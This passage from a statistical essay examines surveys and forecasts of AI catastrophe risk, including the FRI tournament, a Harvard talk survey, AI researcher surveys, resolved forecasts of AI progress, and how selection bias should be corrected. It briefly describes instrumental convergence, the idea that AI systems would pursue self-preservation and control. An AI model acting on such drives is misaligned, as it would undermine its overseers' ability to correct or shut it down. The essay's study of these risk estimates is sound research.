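The 2026 panel fits this pattern. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts, 70% compared with 62%, although the superforecasters in 2022 were less worried than experts about human extinction.

### An evening at Harvard

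*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how about an hour of argument affected a general audience's views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Around 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

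The survey asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The movement depended on how much people already knew.

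| Had previously heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row is based on two people, so it's weak evidence that experts become less worried. The rest of the table looks like what we'd expect if the talk gave newcomers arguments that others had already taken into account.

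Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal were no more worried than those who had heard a little, which counts against that reading. If arguments like these had permanently raised their estimates, they should have started higher. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may later meet good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title may also be unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares also mention social pressure, since someone who has just listened to a speaker may feel obliged to agree. A later survey of the same audience would have helped to separate these explanations, but they did not conduct one.

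The audience did not converge. Afterwards, at least half put the risk at 60% or more, while 35% still put it below 40%.

### Have the experts heard the arguments at all?

The people in these studies had at least been in the same room or comment thread. Experts in an ordinary survey may never have come across the arguments that divide them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested this with 111 AI experts, most of them academics and about 9% safety researchers.

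Field asked experts how well they knew instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is one of the basic arguments for AI risk, yet 63% of the experts had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term. It's therefore hard to claim that every expert has considered these arguments. Some may know the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term, though, because 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

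The experts who knew the term were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. It also doesn't show that learning the term changed their views, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger.

Field's survey included an experiment that avoids this problem. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading, and the passages had no clear effect on their answers. The test was weak, because the passages took under five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey,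 but the result still counts against the idea that one good essay would change sceptical experts' minds.

A much larger survey supports the same conclusion. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Kestin and Soares took their wording from one of its questions, which 1,321 researchers answered with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

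Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, looked separately at researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The subject had come up in their conversations a few times at most. Their median estimate was also 5%. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

This result counts against the view that the safety literature makes researchers worried, since people who have barely met its arguments can't have got their 5% from them. They may have absorbed the general idea from films and news stories, or they may have picked 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The result counts equally against the view that researchers dismiss the danger only until they look into it, because looking into it seems to raise the median little if at all.

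Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts has not yet listed them on its blog. They may show whether the two medians still match.

### A rough figure for σ

These results allow rough estimates of σ, though none of the studies was designed to measure it. The calculations below assume that each group's estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds.

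If the 2023 researchers' answers follow a bell curve in log-odds centred on 5%, the standard deviation must be about 2.4 to give a mean of 16.2%. That curve would put 38% of the answers above 10%, close to the actual figure of roughly 40% that Field cites from AI Impacts. In the Harvard audience, 35% of people answered below 40% and the median was above 60%, so a bell curve would need a standard deviation of at least 2.

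| Group | Exposure to the arguments | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Work in the field | About 1.3 |
| Harvard audience, 2026, after the talk | The same event | At least 2 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Anything from none to a lot | About 2.4 |
| Tournament participants, 2022 | Four months of written exchange | At least 4 |

The groups differ in too many ways for the table to show how hearing the same arguments affects disagreement. The tournament, for example, deliberately mixed two kinds of forecaster. Comparisons of the same people before and after hearing the arguments are better evidence, and they mostly show small changes.

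The highest figure also needs caution, because much of the tournament's spread may be noise in how people write down "almost certainly not". On the log-odds scale, one in a million is as far from one in a thousand as one in a thousand is from 50%, but few people have opinions precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. The bell curve is also a poor approximation for probabilities this small.

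Even so, every figure except the safety leaders' is above the 1.5 in the earlier examples, and the safety leaders are a selected group. Suppose σ is 2.4 and people enter the field based only on their estimates. If the most worried 10% of a population centred on 5% entered, their average estimate would be about 78%. Actual entry depends much less neatly on people's estimates, but the private part is clearly large enough for selection to matter.

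### Who answers the survey

People choose whether to answer a survey, which can produce the same kind of bias on a smaller scale. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% replied.

The formula from the previous section, rσλ, shows how much this could matter. At a 15% response rate, λ is 1.55. If σ is 2.4 and the correlation r between the private component of people's estimates and their willingness to respond is only 0.1, the bias is 0.37 in log-odds. A median of 5% among respondents would then mean a median of about 3.5% among everyone invited.

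Grace gives several reasons to think that people worried about AI were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, which limits how many could have been safety researchers. The median estimate is still 5% after excluding everyone who had thought about the subject at least a moderate amount.

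That last check is the strongest, but it can only detect bias from people with an interest in the subject. It could miss bias from optimistic researchers ignoring surveys about the future and pessimistic ones answering them, because both may have given the subject hardly any thought. Grace also found some bias in the opposite direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment.

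### What the question does to the answer

People who quote experts' estimates often present answers to different questions side by side. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three people could hold fairly similar views even though their numbers differ widely.

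Surveys that ask about worries or policies are even harder to compare with estimates. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and presents the answers as a sign that existential risk isn't their main concern. That is compatible with a 5% median, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The survey's response rate was also only 4%, according to Grace. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could favour that whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%, so the result is weak evidence of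 anyone's estimate.

Even small changes in wording can change the estimates. AI Impacts randomly gave the researchers it surveyed one of three versions of the extinction question. Two versions had medians of 5%. The one about humans failing to control AI had a median of 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least one of the medians is wrong. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to framing the question around extinction at all.

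Organisers can also misinterpret an answer when they report it. FRI asked its panel what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average expert answered 23%. FRI's report originally treated this as the probability of rapid progress. After a complaint in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI rewrote the passage to match the question.

Estimates may also depend on who is asking. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested two possible reasons why two groups' estimates differed. People who attach their names to an estimate may be the ones with lower estimates, and respondents may have reacted to knowing that the surveyor worked at MIRI.

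The largest recorded wording effect comes from a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside its 2022 tournament. Some people saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and estimated the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the ones people gave as percentages. That is a difference of almost 14 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics in 2023.

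An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts would be less susceptible because most of them already had considered views. The commenter who had raised the issue replied that a millionfold effect could shrink a lot and still matter. Grace doubts that the effect explains the researchers' 5%, because someone who meant one in a million and felt they had to give a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%. Grace also points out that nobody seems to have replicated the result.

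If FRI had asked only for percentages, any error caused by that format would have affected everyone's answers, so comparing them would not have revealed it. FRI found the problem by asking the question in two ways. When a whole field has accepted an argument, there is no version of the field without the argument to compare it with, so any error the argument causes would have to show up in forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

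## What have resolved forecasts shown about errors everyone shared?

A shared error can show up when an outcome contradicts the whole group or, less reliably, when the whole group changes its mind. Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes, so the best evidence is how the same kinds of forecasters have done on shorter-term questions about AI.

A single outcome can't separate a crowd's shared error, c, from luck, u, meaning everything that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a large crowd forecasts a number, such as an AI system's score on a test. The private noise nearly cancels, so the crowd's average is about θ + c. The outcome is θ + u, so the crowd misses by about c − u. Over many unrelated questions, the luck should cancel and leave the average shared error. But if one unexpected breakthrough decides ten questions, those ten provide little more evidence than one.

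A shared change of mind is also ambiguous, because the group may have received new evidence or corrected an old mistake. People who weigh evidence properly can't predict which way their estimates will move next, so a group whose estimates keep moving in the same direction was probably wrong at the start. A single move is weak evidence of such a mistake.

### The tournament's first outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. Its figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

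| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The olympiad result was not a fluke, since *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got a perfect score the following year.

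If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because all four resulted from the rapid improvement of large language models. It would be fairer to count them as one surprise, which was large for the superforecasters but not very large for the experts, who thought the QuALITY score almost as likely as not.

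The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50, so the groups differed by $1, but even the closer one was $3 too low. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01. The medians were within a factor of two of each other, but both were at least 32 times the actual figure. On both questions, the gap between the groups was a poor guide to how wrong they were.

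The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, as we'd expect if much of each person's error was private. But the median did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and taking the median could not remove an error that both groups made in the same direction.

### A closer set of forecasts

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

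| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
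| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two medians were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. These forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, compared with nearly three years for the tournament's olympiad question, and they had seen ChatGPT and its successors. They were also selected for expecting fast progress, which may have offset the usual error. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance.

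The revenue question shows how a questionnaire can introduce the same error into everyone's answer. The $4.7 billion starting figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they multiplied the starting figure by two or three. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains only part of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which few people foresaw. Some respondents gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% of the SWE-bench ranges.

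Forecasts of the best score on FrontierMath, for example, moved together after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The news was real evidence, but forecasters as a group slightly overreacted to it.

### A prize problem solved early

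In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (quoted in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these problems in 2000, and six were still open. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 (Bazir) and 60% by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues).

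The LEAP panel answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the equations can "blow up".

Mathematicians have argued about whether the result deserves the prize. According to Scientific American, it solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but relies on an outside force that many experts had wanted to exclude. Credit is also disputed. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The credit dispute hardly matters for the panel's question, because "substantially assist" covers joint work.

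The median expert gave this event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and it happened within about a year. On its own, that would be a mild surprise. It is more telling because the panel answered a month or more after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. Its members could have known by then that earlier forecasters had been too cautious about AI and mathematics, but their median was still on the low side.

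isinlor (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a related question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* They were also doubtful, putting the chance at 38% in late 2025. The question was about who would solve the next problem rather than when, so it doesn't test the same belief about speed.

### When the whole panel moves

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question it had also asked in 2025. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions from 1 to 10, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

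| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the same people answered, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The superforecasters raised their forecasts the most and closed about half their gap with the experts. That fits the tournament, where they had underestimated AI by more than the experts had.

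Most individual movement cancelled out. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, while 74% stayed within a level of their first answer. The part of each forecast particular to the individual seems to move a good deal even when the average hardly changes. Although 264 people answered twice, their answers provide only one observation of how the average changed. That change might reflect the strong AI models released between the two answers or a correction of earlier caution, and a larger panel would not help to tell which.

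The update contains no comparable shift in dates, despite its title. FRI also asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, but the panel had not answered this question before. If FRI repeats the question, the answers will show whether all three dates move together, as they would in a shared revision, or only one end of the range moves.

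In the same survey, FRI asked experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, while people were still filling it in, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model nearly reached that level, at 3.1 hours.

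### Separating bias from noise

With enough resolved questions, statisticians can separate a group's consistent error from the scatter in its forecasts. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain their method with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two fair coins will both land heads. The correct answer is 25%.

Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that two fair coins will both land heads. One who sees the first coin will answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so these answers vary because of information. Another sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first. This forecaster also answers 50% or 0%, but the variation is noise because the unrelated coin has nothing to do with the result. A third sees no coin and is biased, always answering 36% because they wrongly believe that each coin has a 60% chance of heads. After one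 round, an answer of 50% could have come from the informed forecaster or the confused one. After many rounds, only the informed forecaster's answers will match the results.

In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* is above zero, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z.

- Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z\*.
- Information is the covariance of Z and Z\*, meaning how far they vary together.
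- Noise is the variance of Z that remains after subtracting that covariance.

Satopää and colleagues applied this to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and used forecasts made 30 days before each answer was known. The tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability and some to teams.

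| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, without and with training | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| Trained people, alone and in teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |

The positive bias means that people expected too much change. Training was meant to correct biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The teams were told to challenge each other and avoid groupthink, so other groups may not correct their shared errors just by talking. The 2022 tournament also had teams and rewards for persuasion, and its participants still underestimated AI.

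Bias in this model is narrower than the shared error c, because it means a tendency to err in the same direction across a whole set of questions. If everyone is too low on one question and too high on the next, the bias can be zero even though they shared both errors. The tournament's participants expected too little change in AI and too much in climate technology, so averaging over the two subjects could make them look unbiased. κ, the standard deviation of the shared error, has to include shared mistakes on individual questions as well as bias.

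Averaging people's forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, reducing noise lowered the Brier score, a measure of error on which 0 is perfect, by 0.07. But averaging also added bias and lost information, which raised the score by 0.02. The bias arises because noise can push a forecast near 0% or 100% only towards the middle. Larger crowds did not remove this bias.

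The method also works on AI forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. Some improved mostly through lower bias and others through more information. The method always requires a set of questions with known answers, and no such set exists for AI catastrophe.

### From speed to danger

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress, which is some reason to think they underestimate its danger too. The expert panel's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, so experts who came to expect faster progress should, by their own figures, become more worried.

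Suppose an expert accepts those two figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. Their overall estimate is 4%. If those chances should be reversed, the corrected estimate is 8%. The figures for danger could also be wrong. If the true ones were a tenth as large, the 8% would fall to 0.8%, and if they were three times as large, it would rise to 24%. The resolved questions test only the forecast of speed, because a result such as an olympiad medal is evidence about what AI can do but provides little evidence about whether people will keep control of it.

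Track records haven't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A commenter on its announcement of the results noticed that some of the best performers in a separate 2023 contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were only a handful of cases and that links within the forecasting community could explain them.

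A few resolved questions concern danger more directly. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training. The forecast erred toward too little concern, but the rating describes what a model might enable somebody to do, and people disagree most about whether that would lead to a catastrophe.

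The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. As with earlier questions, the outcome will be better evidence of how fast AI is advancing than of how dangerous it is.

### Can anyone validate a catastrophe probability?

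The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these estimates. There is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI, as there is for an insurer who estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use, together with the frequency of small impacts, to work out the risk from large asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which people normally trust because of a track record.

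Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

Those numbers assume the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels. Reworking the example this way, with its other assumptions unchanged, reduces the requirement to roughly 100,000 questions under either rule. Only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would matter, since the two forecasters agree on the rest. A determined organisation could collect a thousand such questions. It would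 then know who exaggerates small probabilities in general, which would be useful, but not whether an argument specific to AI had misled everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that combining forecasts helps, because most forecasters might share the same biases. This is the problem of c, and results on the tournament's AI questions support this concern. They do see value in forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record.

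Molly Hickman of Metaculus disagrees about rare events, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for them can be useful to policymakers. Hickman says one benefit is accountability, because numbers let others track who predicts AI progress well. So far, though, FRI's tournament gives little reason to think that good forecasters of AI progress agree about catastrophe.

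Another reply accepts that the estimates are unreliable. In a comment on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought policies should also help if the risk is high. An estimate of 10% that nobody can check might be far too high or far too low, and being unable to check it is no reason to replace it with 0.01%.

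Uncertainty can even raise the probability a person should use. Suppose someone's best guess is 1%, but they think it could be wrong in either direction, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The average of the possible probabilities is then about 4.4%, because an upward error adds far more percentage points than an equal downward error removes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar effect as a reason to expect inflated forecasts, since scoring rules reward people for reporting the average of their range, when the middle of it may be closer to what we mean by a belief. But the average is the right number for weighing costs and benefits. The calculation assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely in log-odds, so someone who thinks experts mostly err upwards would get a lower answer.

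Narayanan and Kapoor expect most errors to be overestimates. They cite reasons such as selection into the field and social pressure within it, and acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons for underestimation. They find those less persuasive and leave them out of the essay, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want governments to restrict AI. But that burden concerns who must justify a policy, and anyone who only wants the most accurate estimate has to consider errors in both directions.

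## How large should a correction for selection be?

Narayanan and Kapoor list selection into the field among their reasons for thinking experts overestimate AI risk. A reader who agrees still has to decide how much to subtract from the field's average. In the model, the right amount is the selection bias, σλ, where σ is the standard deviation of the private noise in experts' estimates and λ measures how selective entry is. Readers can easily subtract too much, because their doubts about an expert's estimate usually cover the shared error as well as the private noise.

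### Which uncertainty counts

Suppose a reader thinks that experts' estimates typically miss the true signal by about 1.5 in log-odds. That 1.5 is a total standard deviation, √(κ² + σ²), which combines the reader's doubts about the shared error with the differences between people. The shared error accounts for a proportion ρ of the variance, so the private parts have a standard deviation of

σ = 1.5 × √(1 − ρ)

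The table shows the resulting bias when a population's estimates centre on 5% and its most worried 10% enter the field, which makes λ 1.755. These figures come from the model, which assumes a bell curve, not from a survey. The last column shows the result for a reader who mistakes the whole 1.5 for σ and so subtracts 2.63 every time.

| ρ | σ | Selection bias | Field's centre | Centre after subtracting 2.63 |
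|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 42% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.86 | 25% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 11% | 0.9% |

A correct adjustment would give 5% in every row. Using the total uncertainty makes the correction too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), which is 1.4 when ρ is 0.5 and 3.2 when it is 0.9.

Doubt about an argument that everyone has accepted is no reason to assume a larger selection bias, because it doesn't make the people a field recruits differ from everyone else. Someone with that doubt should put a wider margin of error around the experts' average, but has no reason to lower the average further for selection. The mistake is tempting because it sounds modest to say that nobody really knows how dangerous AI is, so the bias from recruiting worried people must be enormous. A reader who could measure σ directly, by surveying the whole population, wouldn't need to know ρ.

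The winner's curse applies to choosing between AI systems too, because the system with the best score was probably lucky with its test questions. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested eight configurations of one language model on samples of exam questions and reported the best score. When each configuration answered a different eight of 64 questions, the best score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points. When every configuration answered all 64, the overstatement was only 3.1 points.

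Part of that improvement comes from asking each configuration eight times as many questions, which on its own cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.8. Using the same questions for every configuration also helps, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores and so has little effect on which one wins.

### What a perfect correction removes

Now suppose the reader knows the selection bias exactly and subtracts it. In a large field with a fixed number of places, the private noise around the entrants' average nearly cancels, so the field's mean misses the true signal by c + σλ. If the reader has no idea which way the shared error goes, the expected squared error is

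κ² + σ²λ²

The correction removes the second term and leaves the first. As a proportion of the total, it removes

(1 − ρ)λ² / (ρ + (1 − ρ)λ²)

At 10% entry, that is all of the expected squared error if ρ is 0, about 75% if ρ is 0.5, and about 26% if ρ is 0.9. The next table gives the typical size of the error in log-odds (the square root of the expected squared error).

| ρ | No correction | Correction based on σ | Correction based on total uncertainty |
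|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.42 | 2.29 |

In the bottom row, the wrong correction is worse than none. This happens whenever ρ is above 0.75, however selective the field is, because σ is then less than half of the total standard deviation. Subtracting λ times the total standard deviation therefore leaves the average further below the population average than it was above it before.

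Geneticists face the same problem when they measure thousands of genes and follow up those with the largest apparent effects. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, showed that the √(1 − ρ) rule applies here when the true effects are equal. They also simulated 500 measurements at a time and looked at the 25 highest and 25 lowest. Subtracting the correct bias removed about 94% of the squared error when the measurement errors were unrelated, 72% when their correlation was 0.5, and 41% when it was 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, a correction that ignored the correlation made the squared error 2.4 times as large.

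Tan and colleagues solved the problem by repeatedly resampling their data, which preserves the correlations between genes. They could do this because each simulated data set had 50 observations of every gene. Nobody has 50 observations of how experts' estimates of AI catastrophe compare with the truth, so a reader has to estimate σ from differences between people and rely on judgement for κ.

The "no correction" column has an odd feature. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the uncorrected average gets more accurate, although people normally prefer a crowd whose errors are independent. To see why, write T for the total standard deviation. The expected squared error of the uncorrected average is then

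T² × (λ² + ρ(1 − λ²))

The typical error falls as ρ rises if λ is above 1, which happens when fewer than about 38% of the population enter the field. A higher ρ moves variance from the private part of the error to the shared part, and selection multiplies only the private part by λ. If half the population enters, λ is 0.80 and the typical error rises from 1.20 to 1.47 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.9.

This comparison holds the total variance fixed. If everyone accepts a bad argument but they still disagree as much as before, κ rises without σ falling, and the expected error always increases.

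### Correcting the safety leaders' 25%

The February 2026 survey of safety leaders is a good real-world test of how much a correction can achieve. The quartiles of its 59 public answers are 14%, 25% and 50%, or −1.82, −1.10 and 0 in log-odds.

If the leaders were exactly the most worried tenth of some population, only 5% of that population would be above the leaders' median. On a bell curve, that median would be 1.645 standard deviations (σ) above the population's centre, and the leaders' lower and upper quartiles would be 1.440σ and 1.960σ above it. The quartiles would therefore be 0.520σ apart. They are 1.82 apart in the survey, so σ would be about 3.5. The population's centre would then be 1.645 × 3.5 below the leaders' median, which is near 0.1%.

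The same steps with other assumptions about who entered give very different answers.

| Assumption about the leaders | σ | Population's centre | Quartiles this would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the population | 1.3 | 25% | 12%, 25%, 45% |
| Most worried half | 2.2 | 7% | 13%, 25%, 49% |
| Most worried tenth | 3.5 | 0.1% | 14%, 25%, 50% |
| Most worried 1% | 4.8 | 1 in 800,000 | 14%, 25%, 51% |

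The last column shows that the survey provides little evidence about which row is right. All four assumptions give quartiles within a few percentage points of the actual ones, and 59 answers are too few to distinguish them, especially since people round their answers. Yet the population's centre varies across them from 25% to about one in a million. The survey contains only people who got in, so what everyone else thinks is a guess based on the bell curve.

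At best, each of these centres is an estimate of the population's average, θ + c, rather than of the risk itself, because that average still includes any mistake that everyone makes. It is also unclear whether the population is AI researchers, people who have read about existential risk, or everyone with the skills to do the work, and these groups may have quite different averages.

The sharp cut-off also doesn't fit the lowest answer, which was 5%. The minimum would have been about 7% if only the most worried half had been selected, and about 9% if only the most worried tenth had been. So at least one person was included for a reason other than a high estimate.

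### When worry is only part of the reason

When people also enter for other reasons, the bias is rσλ, where r is the correlation between the private part of their estimate and their tendency to enter. If r is 0.3, the right correction is 30% as large as it would be under a sharp cut-off.

The λ in this formula depends on the bell curve, but the principle doesn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any set of numbers, a sample's average minus the population's average is exactly

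d × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

f is the share of the population in the sample, and d is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether they are in the sample. If the sample is exactly the top 10% of a bell curve, d is 0.585 and the square root is 3, so their product is the familiar 1.755.

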